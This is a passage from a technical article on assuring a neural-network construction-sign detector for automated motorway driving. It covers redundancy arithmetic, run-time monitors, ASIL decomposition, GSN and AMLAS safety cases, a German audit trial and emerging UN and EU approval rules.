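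Safety and security analyses can rate the same weakness differently. Networks sometimes produce detections that make no physical sense, such as a pedestrian floating in the air. The proposal rates the safety impact of this as relatively low but the security risk as higher, because an attacker could cause it deliberately. It rates a sticker that makes a vehicle look like empty road as a high risk, although the attacker has to get close to the vehicle to attach it. It also rates manipulated training images as a high risk and considers them easy to introduce. The remedy is to monitor the integrity of the dataset, which a team focused only on weather might overlook.

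Keeping the two sets of ratings separate is sensible because a team can estimate exposure to fog from past drives, but not exposure to sabotage. Attacks may be close to nonexistent until somebody publishes a method and others copy it. An attacker can also choose the worst place, such as the last warning sign before a lane shift. If analysts gave deliberate tampering the lowest exposure class in the safety analysis, the ASIL would drop without the problem being solved.

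For construction signs, a joint safety and security analysis would also have to cover the many cases between mud and sophisticated attacks, such as when someone sprays paint on a sign or turns it to face the hedge without intending to fool a neural network. The safety team can include such signs in its tests for obscuration and damage, and estimate how common they are from road inspections. The security team can then concentrate on patterns designed to fool a network, because road inspections can't provide a useful estimate of how often those occur.

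## Backup channels and run-time monitors

A detector that misses 2% of construction signs is 2,000 times worse than the provisional target of one overlooked roadworks entry in 100,000. The rest of the vehicle has to make up the difference. A second sensor can look for the roadworks themselves, a map or the road authority's notices can announce them, and the tracker can combine many frames. The car can also run a monitor, software that checks the detector during the drive and raises an alarm when its output looks doubtful. The driving function then slows the car or hands control to the driver.

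### Two channels that each miss 2%

Suppose a second channel also misses 2% of roadworks, and a report from either channel is enough to trigger the handover. If the misses are independent, the car overlooks 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of the entries, or 0.04%. But suppose a tenth of each channel's misses have a cause that defeats both channels at once. The car then overlooks

0.1 × 0.02 + (0.9 × 0.02)² ≈ 0.0023

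of the entries, or about 0.2%. Most of these come from the shared causes, so further channels hardly help.

| Channels, each missing 2% | Entries overlooked per 100,000 if all misses are independent | Entries overlooked per 100,000 if a tenth of the misses are common to all channels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 40 | 232 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 201 |

Three independent channels, each with a 2% miss rate, would just meet the target. Adding more channels with the same miss rate does not remove the need to limit shared failures, because the target can be met only if at most one in 2,000 of each channel's misses has a cause common to all channels.

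If either channel can trigger the handover, the false reports from both also add up. Requiring both channels to agree would remove most false reports, but the car would miss almost 4% of the roadworks, twice as many as with the detector alone.

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) describe a design for driverless freight trains in which a voter registers an obstacle as soon as either of two channels reports one. They accept the false reports that result. They want one channel to use conventional image processing without AI, so that the two are less likely to fail together, and they require a statistical test of the channels' independence.

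Such a test is practical only for large dependencies. Of 50 roadworks that the detector misses, an independent second channel would miss about one, and a channel with the shared causes above would miss about six. Collecting those 50 misses takes about 2,500 entries, or 25,000 hours of driving at one entry per ten hours. The team still needs 300,000 entries with no joint miss to show, without assuming independence, that the pair misses at most one entry in 100,000, which is as many as a single system would need.

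Tracking over time is the weakest form of redundancy, because errors such as missing a mud-covered sign persist from frame to frame. Letting several networks take turns on successive frames adds variety. *You can have your ensemble and run it too* (2023) found that such an ensemble recognises unfamiliar input better than a single network. Networks trained on the same images would still all be affected by any gap in those images.

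### Causes that defeat several channels at roadworks

If a road crew never puts up the sign, or the wind blows it over, every channel that looks for signs fails, however many cameras the car has. Only a channel that recognises barriers, panels or machines can still help. If the crew starts work early without telling anyone, there may be neither a sign nor an entry in the road authority's database.

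An outdated map affects only the map channel unless the software also uses the map to reject implausible detections. If it does, a missing entry makes the car discard a sign that the detector found, so both channels fail from a shared cause. It is safer to let the map add roadworks but not reject detections.

Even when official notices exist, they can be inaccurate or late. Wullrich and colleagues compared eleven construction sites in Berlin with the city's online portal. The portal listed nine of them, but none of the entries matched the location they measured. Some entries were half a block away, and others did not show that a whole lane was closed. One site they recorded in November 2024 appeared in the portal only in late April 2025. The portal also sometimes marked a whole section of motorway as a construction site. This last error is harmless for a motorway pilot because it only switches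 the function off for longer than necessary, but a late or misplaced entry can leave the function on at a construction site.

### Camera and lidar in Berlin

The same researchers, at Freie Universität Berlin, built a system that recognises barriers, cones and vertical panels and locates roadworks. It is therefore a candidate for the channel that still works when the sign is missing. They pre-trained a YOLO network on the adapted American images and then trained it on their own images.

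The network draws boxes around roadwork objects in the camera image. Six low-resolution lidar sensors supply the outlines of all nearby obstacles, regardless of type. The software projects these outlines into the image and accepts a match if the intersection over union (IoU) of a box and an outline is above 0.5. It then tracks the object and groups neighbouring objects into one site, for example if two panels stand no more than 12 metres apart along the road.

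The software accepts an object only after detecting it more than once. It requires five detections at 50 km/h, three at 80 km/h and two at 100 km/h, because a faster car has fewer frames in which to detect the object. The protection against false reports is therefore weakest at motorway speed.

Wullrich and colleagues tested location accuracy by replaying recorded drives past the eleven sites, none of which they had used for training. A much finer lidar supplied the reference positions. Over nearly 100 measurements, the mean error was 0.32 metres, which is small enough to tell which lane a barrier is in.

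Recognition was less complete. The researchers set high confidence cut-offs to avoid needless braking, which raised precision to about 99% or more but lowered recall for barriers and left-pointing panels from roughly 90% to 75%. They attribute most misses to distant objects that the car would detect as it came closer. The network found all the relevant objects at the eleven sites, but a system that misses up to 24% of sites could also produce that result.

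The arithmetic above for a second channel also does not apply to the lidar, so multiplying the miss rates of camera and lidar would be wrong. The software records an object as roadworks only if the network recognises it and the lidar sees it. Cones, for instance, are so small that the lidar detects them only at close range. The lidar can bridge a few frames in which the network loses an object it has already recognised, but it mostly improves the position estimate and filters out errors.

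The system tracks objects only within 50 metres, which a car at 130 km/h covers in 1.4 seconds. That is enough time to slow by about 20 km/h with moderate braking, but not to hand control to the driver. Wullrich and colleagues present the system mainly as a way to keep roadwork maps up to date, and their evaluation fits that purpose. A safety argument would also need the rate of overlooked sites per hour of driving, the distance at which the car first recognised each site, separate results for night and bad weather, and tests in which the system made driving decisions, none of which the evaluation provides.

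### ASIL decomposition

ISO 26262 gives credit for redundancy through ASIL decomposition, in which a team replaces one strict requirement with two redundant ones, one or both at a lower level. A requirement at ASIL D may become two at ASIL B, one at C and one at A, or one at D and one with no ASIL. Part 9 of the standard (ISO, 2018) covers this method and the analysis of dependent failures, in which engineers look for anything that could disable both redundant elements, such as a common power supply.

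*ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) states that ASIL decomposition requires two sufficiently independent elements, each able to achieve the safety goal without the other. If the elements are not independent enough, both keep the original ASIL.

Decomposition reduces only the required rigour of development. Two ASIL B channels can each miss 2% of roadworks and have a tenth of those misses in common, and the notation "B + B = D" would not show this. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), whose writers helped develop the standard, reports that companies do not always apply the method as intended. One reason is that designers start with components that already have an ASIL and add up the levels until they reach the one they need.

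Splitting a safety requirement into an ASIL D part and a part with no ASIL is tempting for trained networks because, as Volkswagen's software company CARIAD notes, ISO/PAS 8800 leaves open how a network could achieve an ASIL. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) proposes a monitor outside the network that detects dangerous situations and then stops the software or substitutes a safe value. If engineers analyse and remove the causes that could make both the network and the monitor fail, they can treat the network as unrelated to safety and develop only the monitor to the full ASIL.

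### Whether a simple monitor can carry the strict part

A run-time monitor works well where the danger is easy to measure. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mobile factory robot that must not hit people. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the monitor compares it with the braking distance. The monitor does not need to recognise a person, because stopping for every obstacle is acceptable in a factory.

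On a road, the same approach is often too cautious. Ferreira and colleagues note that a laser cannot tell a pedestrian from a vehicle, so an emergency-braking monitor that relied on it would have to stop the car for everything. Monitoring is even harder for construction signs, because the detector gives the same output when there is no sign as when it misses one. The monitor can distinguish these cases only if it has some evidence of the roadworks. To get that evidence by reading signs from camera pixels, it would have to do the same task for which the team needed a trained network.

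The conditions for decomposition require an ASIL D monitor paired with a network that has no ASIL to keep the car out of roadworks by itself. A conventional monitor that checks for frozen images, software crashes or impossible values cannot do this. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) distinguishes these checks, which rules handle well, from predicting that a network has missed something.

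Engineers can assign narrower requirements to a conventional monitor. It can measure image contrast and switch the driving function off in thick fog, or use radar and lidar to brake for a parked works vehicle. Both prevent some of the crashes that follow a missed sign, but neither helps when a lane has shifted on a clear day and has no obstacle in it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) formalizes this limit. It studies architectures in which a trustworthy safety layer protects against faults in a learned one, and its guarantee does not extend to functions that the safety layer neither monitors nor controls. Proving that the car will brake for obstacles therefore does not establish that it will notice roadworks.

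ISO 26262 calls for more than a monitor at ASIL D, the highest level. According to Salay and colleagues, the standard highly recommends graceful degradation, such as switching to a reduced function, for ASIL C software, and adds independent parallel redundancy for ASIL D. For roadworks, the closest match to this redundancy is a separate channel that recognises barriers and panels, and that channel will probably contain a trained network too.

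### Four kinds of monitor

Since simple rules cannot recognise a missed sign, researchers have turned to monitors that look for indirect symptoms.

| Kind of monitor | What it checks | How a missed sign can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Input novelty | Whether the image resembles the training images | The image is ordinary and the network simply errs |
| Internal activations | Whether values inside the network resemble those that accompany errors | The monitor is usually a trained model with errors of its own |
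| Output plausibility | Whether detections obey rules, for example that objects do not vanish | A sign that the network never detected breaks no rule |
| Uncertainty estimate | How confident the network is, or whether several networks agree | Without a detection there is no confidence score |

*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) reviewed monitors that leave the network unchanged and concluded that no single one covers all the risks. Hacker and Seewig had already applied this reasoning to traffic signs in *Insufficiency-Driven DNN Error Detection in the Context of SOTIF* (2023). They ran several monitors side by side, each aimed at a different weakness of the network. One tested its sensitivity to small image changes, another used its confidence scores, and a third examined which parts of the image had influenced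 the answer. A further model combined the monitors' outputs to predict whether a triggering condition was present. Hacker and Seewig used a small classifier and a YOLOv2 detector on German traffic-sign images and computer-generated driving scenes.

### Unfamiliar images and actual errors

Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024) describes a novelty monitor for a traffic-sign classifier. The developers corrupted German sign images with effects such as blur and fog, sorted them into batches of 50 and measured each batch's statistical distance from the training data. They then fitted a curve that converts this distance into an expected error rate. In the demonstration, batches of ordinary signs scored between 0 and 0.11, while batches of house numbers scored between 0.88 and 1.00.

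The separation is clean, but house numbers look nothing like traffic signs. A motorway camera is far more likely to record a familiar sign under slightly unusual conditions. The method also needs batches, and recording 50 frames at 30 frames per second takes 1.7 seconds, which is most of the time the car takes to cover the last 80 metres before the sign. More seriously, the demonstration uses cropped signs, so it does not cover signs that the detector missed.

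Unfamiliar images also don't always cause errors. In Fraunhofer IESE's other example, a monitor for a person detector gave ordinary street scenes a score of about 0.44 because they differed from the training photographs, but the demonstration does not include the detector's error rate on those scenes. Ferreira and colleagues argue that researchers should judge monitors by how well they catch wrong answers, since a detector can get some unfamiliar images right and some familiar ones wrong.

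Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested a monitor that rejects images in which a YOLO network has probably missed a person. It compares the network's internal values with a description of the same image from DINO, a large general-purpose vision network, and treats a mismatch as a warning. The detector found 64.3% of the people without a monitor and 84.5% in the images the monitor accepted, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. With three novelty-detection methods at the same false-alarm rate, it found only 65.1% to 65.5%, hardly better than if images were rejected at random.

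The gain was smaller in bad weather, where recall rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. The car must also run a second large network on each image the monitor checks, so the "simple monitor" of the decomposition argument has become as hard to assure as the detector.

### Alarms from inside the network

Monitors that use only the detector's internal values need much less computation. Researchers usually score them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen frame with an error gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen frame without one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

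Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, trained a small monitoring model to combine values from several layers of a camera detector and predict whether the detector had missed a vehicle or person. The monitor's AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.91 across two detectors and two driving datasets. At the chosen alarm thresholds, it failed to flag 3% to 21% of the frames with a miss. Some of its apparent false alarms were frames in which the detector had found real vehicles that the labellers had left out.

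In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tracked simple statistics of a lidar detector's internal values over several frames, reasoning that failures often build up as an object becomes hidden. Adding this memory raised the monitor's AUROC only from 0.686 to 0.704. When set to catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, the monitor also raised false alarms in 76% of the frames without one. When set to catch half, it raised false alarms in 24%.

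Their comparison also shows that confidence scores work badly for this purpose. A monitor that raised an alarm when the detector's highest score was low had an AUROC of 0.436, worse than guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that crowded scenes contain more objects to miss but also more that the detector finds with high confidence. The same problem could occur in a motorway frame if the detector missed a construction sign beside a clearly visible speed-limit sign.

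### Rules for the detector's output

A run-time monitor can use a rule to flag when an object disappears from a detector's output. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, required a pedestrian detector to keep reporting anyone within 30 metres, with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. Software translated this rule into a small monitor whose computing time was less than 0.1% of the network's. In 100 difficult simulated scenarios, the detector broke the rule 31 times, and the monitor flagged 29 of these failures. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios.

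This is a strong result for flickering detections, and the same rule could catch a construction sign that the detector finds at 70 metres and loses at 50. It could not catch a sign that the detector never finds, because there would be nothing to track. The two failures that the monitor missed point to the same limit. In both, the network had confidently labelled a pedestrian as another kind of object, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a new rule forbidding this, but as written it refers to the pedestrian's true class, which is available in a simulator but not on the road.

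A second sensor can supply some of the missing information. Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, describe a monitor that compares the objects that separate camera and lidar networks detect in a zone ahead of the car. The size of the zone depends on factors such as speed. If the two lists of objects disagree, the monitor raises an alarm without having to determine which network is right. They tested this on a model car in a laboratory and assessed the results qualitatively, so there is no miss rate yet. If both networks miss the same object, the monitor raises no alarm, so shared causes of failure remain a problem.

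### Needless handovers

None of the newer results concerns construction signs, but the figures give a rough idea of how much improvement is still needed. If the detector misses 2% of entries and a monitor catches 95% of those misses, the car still overlooks 0.1% of entries, which is 100 times the target. To meet the target, the monitor would have to catch 99.95% of the detector's misses.

The monitor would also have to raise few false alarms. Suppose it makes one decision per second, and drivers tolerate one needless handover in ten hours. Then at most one decision in 36,000, or about 0.003%, may be a false alarm. Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor has a false-alarm rate of 5%. Requiring several alarms in a row would lower the rate, but by less than if frames were independent, because neighbouring frames look alike.

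The car can respond to a monitor alarm with something milder than a handover. It could slow down slightly, or accept construction signs at a lower confidence cut-off for the next few hundred metres. False alarms then cause little disruption, so the team can make the monitor more sensitive. Slowing from 130 to 100 km/h shortens the distance covered in a ten-second takeover period by 83 metres, which leaves more road for detecting the next sign in the series.

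## The written safety argument and its audit

To decide whether a car may go on sale, an assessor needs a written argument explaining how results such as a recall figure, a list of label checks and a fog test together show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Someone other than whoever wrote the argument has to check it. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves each project to construct its own argument.

### Claims, strategies, context and evidence

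Engineers often draw a safety argument in goal structuring notation (GSN), a type of diagram with a different shape for each kind of statement. A rectangle contains a goal, a claim that can be true or false. A parallelogram contains a strategy, which explains how several smaller claims together support a larger one. Rounded boxes give context, such as which roads belong to the ODD. Circles point to evidence, such as a test report, and ovals hold assumptions that the writers accept without proof.

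For example, the claim "the detector finds construction signs at night" could rest on the strategy "argue separately for lit and unlit roads", with a test report for each. A reader can object that one of the reports is wrong. A reader can also object that the strategy leaves out roads where lit and unlit stretches alternate and the camera has to keep adjusting, so the claim may be false even if both reports are right. Gaps in the strategy are harder to find than errors in a report because the diagram still shows support beneath every claim.

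### An argument for the construction-sign detector

Hawkins builds the stop-sign argument in five fragments, adding one after each stage. The table applies the same five fragments to the construction-sign detector, assuming that the vehicle team allows the detector to miss 2% of roadworks entries and relies on two other channels to catch nearly all of those it misses.

| Fragment | Claim | Evidence | Where the inference could fail |
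|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | In its ODD, the detector overlooks at most 2% of roadworks entries | Hazard analysis, ODD description | The 2% is low enough only if the other channels rarely miss the same roadworks |
| Requirements | A network that finds 98% of construction signs in time, at the car's confidence cut-off, stays within this limit | Calculation from frames to signs, tests of the tracker | Misses persist from frame to frame, so a good score per frame can hide signs missed entirely |
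| Data | The images represent the roads in the ODD | Dataset requirements, label checks | There are no images of a condition that nobody thought to list |
| Model | The chosen network offers the best trade-off between missed and false signs | Development log, internal test results | The best of many candidates may have been lucky on the test images |
| Verification | The chosen network finds 98% of the signs in images that played no part in its development | 470 of 480 construction signs recognised | The images are crops of only about 16 signs |

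Strictly speaking, 10 misses in 480 is 2.1%, so the detector falls just short of the requirement even on its own test images.

Choosing the network with the best test score can overstate its performance, and none of the earlier steps would reveal this. Suppose a team trains 20 networks, each of which would recognise 98% of signs on the road, and tests them all on 480 images. If their errors were unrelated, the best of the 20 would typically score about 99%, and the team would choose it over others that are just as good. Hawkins's remedy is for people outside the development team to create a separate verification dataset. This removes the effect of luck on the chosen network's score, but both groups may still overlook the same conditions if they work from the same list.

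Hawkins describes the five fragments as the complete argument for the component, but the example ends with verification and does not describe how the team installs the network in the car and tests it there. A team could therefore complete all five fragments for a detector that later fails because engineers compressed it for a smaller processor or mounted the camera at a different height.

A safety argument that makes a numerical claim should also quantify its assumptions. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, give the example of a stop-sign detector that may miss 0.2% of signs. They estimate that 0.05% of its use will fall outside the conditions it was built for, for instance because the car crosses a border, and count all of this use as failure. The tests must then show a miss rate of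 at most about 0.15%. With the provisional target of one overlooked roadworks entry in 100,000, the same 0.05% would be 50 times the allowance unless another channel covered those cases.

### AMLAS

The method behind Hawkins's example comes from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with an argument pattern, which is a GSN diagram with blanks for the team's own claims and evidence. If a stage gives a poor result, the team may have to return to any earlier stage.

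The top claim is that the component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in the defined environment. The strategy beneath it splits the argument into two main branches, development and deployment. The deployment branch consists of the installation work missing from the stop-sign example.

AMLAS requires the team to translate each vehicle-level requirement into one it can measure on the network. In the guidance's example, a component must identify pedestrians in their correct position when the car is 50 metres from a crossing. The matching rule for the network is that no bounding box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the pedestrian. As with signs, a box that is too large can make the pedestrian seem closer, here at 45 metres instead of 50. Whether that error is acceptable depends on the braking system, and the team cannot establish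 it just by filling in the argument pattern correctly.

The most important assumption is that the allocated requirements are correct. Hawkins and colleagues state this assumption and leave the proof to the safety case for the whole vehicle. A team could therefore follow AMLAS perfectly with a limit of 20% missed signs and produce a valid argument that fails to show the vehicle is safe. This is why the guidance warns against using the method in isolation.

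### From errors in single frames to crashes

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) try to supply the connection that AMLAS assumes. They criticise an earlier template that contained one claim about crashes per million miles and another about the share of images in which a network identifies traffic lights, without showing how that share affects the crash rate.

The team starts with the hazardous misperception pattern, which combines a driving situation with a sequence of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. For the highway pilot, the situation could be a lane shift at roadworks, and the errors could be missing the sign in so many frames that the tracker confirms it too late. As in BMW's framework, the team multiplies the rate of the situation by the probabilities of the error sequence and of a resulting crash. With the figures behind the provisional target,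 this gives 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁸ crashes per hour. The sum of the crash rates for all patterns, plus an allowance for situations nobody identified, must stay below the limit for the vehicle.

The probability of the error sequence is an average over conditions such as weather and light. Suppose 2% of roadworks entries happen in fog, and the car misses one in 10,000 of those and one in 200,000 of the rest. The average is 0.02 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.98 × 5 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁶, which is within the target. Fog accounts for only 2% of the entries but 29% of the misses, so the team knows that extra data from fog would help most.

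The final step connects the sequence to errors in individual frames. Salay and colleagues allow for dependence between frames, which simpler calculations ignore. They suggest treating position errors caused by rain as independent from frame to frame, but not errors caused by the reflective surface of an oncoming car, which stays in view. Mud on a construction sign also stays in view, so the team would need a different formula for muddy signs than for rain.

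This structure also makes a retrained detector easier to assess. The driving situations and their frequencies stay the same, so only the measured error rates at the bottom of the argument need to be checked again.

The proposal's allowance for unidentified situations is weak. Salay and colleagues suggest using a United States catalogue of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, and basing the allowance on the remaining 0.6%. They acknowledge that this assumes automated cars crash in the same ways as human drivers do. A car that keeps driving itself into roadworks outside its ODD is a counterexample.

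The other weakness is statistical. To allow for a limited sample, the safety argument adds a margin proportional to √(m(1 − m)/N), where m is the measured error rate and N is the number of test images. If the network makes no errors in testing, m and the margin are both zero, so the formula gives an upper limit of zero for the error rate. But with 300 independent images and no misses, the true miss rate could still be about 1%. The formula therefore fails for the very accurate detectors that a safety argument needs.

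### A complete safety case for a pedestrian detector

Few complete safety cases for trained networks are open to inspection. When a member of a safety mailing list asked in October 2025 whether Waymo's driverless cars had a public, externally verified safety case, the safety researcher Peter Ladkin did not know of one (Ladkin (2025), in *Waymo cars coming to London*). Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a complete safety case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs in a driving simulator. The software and the safety case are both free to reuse. Borg and colleagues describe their work as the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people who did not write it.

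The SMIRK paper argues only that the evidence for the network is sufficient within a deliberately minimal ODD, which is a narrower claim than its title suggests. The evidence consists of the 34 documents and other items that AMLAS calls for, including requirements, datasets and test results. SMIRK's developers tested the network on images it had not seen in training, then ran the whole braking system in the simulator, because many dangerous failures do not show up when a team tests only the network. SMIRK also has a run-time check that looks for input unlike its training data.

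SMIRK has never braked a real car, and its safety argument does not cover deliberate attacks. Its training images are also simulated, and Borg and colleagues warn that such images particularly limit the validity of the negative examples, meaning images of things that are not pedestrians. A simulator contains only the objects that somebody has modelled, so simulated tests provide little evidence of how a detector handles the variety of objects on a real street. A construction-sign detector trained this way might report advertising boards as signs because its training images included none.

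The project is more useful as a test of the method than as evidence about pedestrian detection. Even this small ODD produced a large safety case, and a safety case for motorways in all weathers would be far larger. The team found that the formula for choosing among candidate networks contained important trade-offs, so everyone on the project had to agree on it. For construction signs, such a formula would have to set how many needless handovers are acceptable to avoid one missed sign.

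### The German audit trial

SMIRK's developers wrote their own safety argument, while a German project looked at what an auditor could check. The project brought together the car supplier ZF, the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues), presented in 2023, sets out 50 requirements, each graded by ASIL, covering matters such as performance, robustness, explanations and documentation.

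To try out three of them, they considered ten driving functions and chose an assistant that shows traffic signs to the driver. It was simple and needed few resources, but they rated its relevance to safety as low. They trained a ResNet-18 on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, the same type of network and images as in the Fraunhofer IKS example.

| Requirement | What the auditors did | Verdict |
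|---|---|---|
| Performance stays within the allowed worst-case error | Added artificial heavy rain to 2,580 images and required more than 90% accuracy; the network reached about 79% | Fail |
| Training, test and evaluation data are independent | Examined the documentation, code and contents of the datasets | Pass |
| Explanations of the network's decisions support a comparison with the intended design | Made heat maps for 60 images of each sign class and inspected them | Pass |

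The network also failed a version of the first test in which software made small changes to the pixels to mislead it, and its accuracy fell to about 21%.

The rain verdict depends on a 90% limit and a rain strength that the auditors chose only as examples, and they say experts would have to justify both for a real product. Overall accuracy, like an mAP over all classes, can also hide a failure on one sign. With 60 images for each of the 43 classes, a network that recognised everything except construction signs would score 98% and pass.

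The independence check is sound in principle. The auditors explain that images from one recording of a scene should not appear in more than one dataset, and they report that the three datasets were disjoint. But this benchmark has many frames of each sign, so an auditor would also have to trace every image back to its physical sign.

The heat maps are weaker evidence than the verdict suggests. The auditors passed the network because it relied mostly on the centre of the image, which is where the benchmark's crops place the sign. A network that used only the colour of the border could pass as well as one that recognised the digging figure.

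The trial covered only a classifier, so the auditors could not check whether a system finds signs in a full camera frame, how it behaves on the car's hardware or what the car does with the result. The same group wrote the requirements, trained the network and judged it. They planned to try the remaining requirements, test with real hardware and develop a formal technical guideline. They had complained that no standard dealt with AI in vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800 has since done so, but it does not set the limits that the auditors had to invent.

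### Assurance or rationalisation

People disagree about whether a written argument makes a product safer or merely justifies a decision to sell it. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, note that engineers sometimes use GSN only to document decisions they have already made. They add that the notation shows how an argument is organised but gives little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough.

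The German trial shows how easily this could happen. A team that got 79% shortly before a launch could lower the limit to 75%, add that the driver remains responsible, and draw an equally tidy diagram. A team could face a similar temptation after a result like that of Hawkins's fog test, where the network met its requirement only up to a certain level of haze. It could ask for a narrower ODD or quietly reword the claim.

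Defenders of safety arguments reply that teams should start writing them earlier. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) adds an argument to each step of designing an automated driving function. A team that writes "the images represent all the roads in the ODD" before collecting any images will plan to collect some at night, instead of writing the claim a month before the launch and then looking for reasons why night images are unnecessary.

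Both sides can cite these projects. SMIRK's developers had to decide trade-offs that they might otherwise have left to a default setting, and the German auditors published a failure. But neither project compared a product developed with a written argument to one developed without, so they do not show that writing one reduces accidents. An assessor can at least check whether the team fixed its limits before it saw the results, whether it kept the failed tests, and whether the argument ever led to a change in the detector or its ODD.

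### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

The team can also guard against rationalisation by looking for reasons why the argument might be wrong, which engineers call defeaters. In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, the team writes defeaters into the argument beside the claims they could undermine, then has to refute each one or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk.

An obvious defeater for the claim that the test images represent the roads in the ODD is that the German benchmark contains no images taken at night. The team can refute this defeater by collecting night images and testing again, or remove it by limiting the driving function to daylight. If the team does neither, the defeater stays in the document for the assessor to see, whereas an ordinary GSN diagram could omit it.

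Assurance 2.0 also restricts the ways in which one claim may support another. Chen and colleagues list five permitted steps. A step can have a side claim that states why it is justified. For construction signs, they could look like this:

| Step | Example | Side claim |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion (making a claim specific) | "Safe at roadworks" becomes "overlooks at most one entry in 100,000" | This rate is an acceptable risk |
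| Substitution (replacing one claim with another) | "Finds signs on the road" becomes "finds signs in the test images" | The test images represent the road |
| Decomposition (splitting a claim) | The claim splits into day, night, rain and fog | These cases cover the whole ODD |
| Calculation | The team multiplies the miss rates of three channels | The channels fail independently |
| Evidence incorporation | 470 of 480 correct answers support a recall of 98% on the test images | The labels are correct |

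Most of the serious objections to the detector concern the side claims, which conventional diagrams often leave unstated because these claims belong to the lines between the boxes.

A team may miss some defeaters, especially if the same people write the claims and look for objections to them. Chen and colleagues, who include an engineer from the self-driving company Wayve, therefore propose a checklist. In each phase of development, the team considers people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. For labelling, this might prompt questions about tired staff, faulty drawing tools and unclear rules for taped-over signs. The checklist makes omissions less likely but doesn't rule them out.

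Their case study is an end-to-end system, in which AI handles everything from sensor data to driving. Such a system may have no separate sign detector whose recall a team could measure. Much of the construction-sign argument would then not apply, and the team would have to base its argument on the behaviour of the whole car.

Better notation cannot make up for missing knowledge. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium 2026, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) analyse the causes of uncertainty in arguments about autonomous AI systems and conclude that gaps remain before these systems can reach integrity comparable to that of conventional safety-critical systems. They propose extending the usual methods and combining them in one framework, but say only that this "may go some way" towards reducing the gaps. Their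 caution carries some weight because Burton, as Ladkin mentions, convenes the ISO working group on AI safety in road vehicles.

### Voluntary standards and approval law

ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, for example when a carmaker requires a supplier to follow them. AMLAS and the British stop-sign example are guidance, and the German auditors' requirements are a research proposal.

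Vehicle approval is a legal requirement, and a safety argument is increasingly part of it. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* notes that international regulation already requires one for automated vehicles. In countries that apply UN Regulation No. 157, it is still the relevant rule for a motorway pilot that needs a driver ready to take over. The European Union has separate rules for fully automated vehicles. The amending regulation issued in March (European Union, 2026) states that approval authorities, or the technical services working for them, assess the automated driving system against detailed annexes. The amendment starts to lift the limit on production numbers, first for automated valet parking, according to the recitals on Europalov, a Norwegian site on European law.

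A broader UN regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. The UN's vehicle forum adopted it on 24 June (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). A notice from the United Nations (2026) records that the Secretary-General received the draft, numbered 185, on 28 July. It counts as adopted unless enough countries object within six months of the notification, so that can happen in late January 2027 at the earliest.

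The forum passed the same rules under two treaties. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that countries in the 1958 agreement will accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted for the rules under a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition. Neither version covers driver assistance, where the driver remains in charge. The highway pilot should fall within the new rules because it performs the whole driving task while switched on.

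Manufacturers will have to provide evidence that the system "poses no unreasonable risk", submit their safety management to audits, and monitor performance after release. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human, the standard Hawkins used for fog.

A session report from March 2026 on GlobalAutoRegs describes the drafts as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This suits trained networks, since no fixed test could cover every road. But an approval authority may then receive an argument like the one for the construction-sign detector and have to decide for itself whether 16 test signs are enough.

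Assessors will get some help from a guidance document on the new rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its May 2026 draft explains the safety case requirements, among other things, without adding new obligations. The document was still under revision in September. In October, the US road safety regulator NHTSA submitted a list of possible chapters for further work on automated driving, including separate ones on safety cases and on driving through roadworks.

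## Evidence gathered after release

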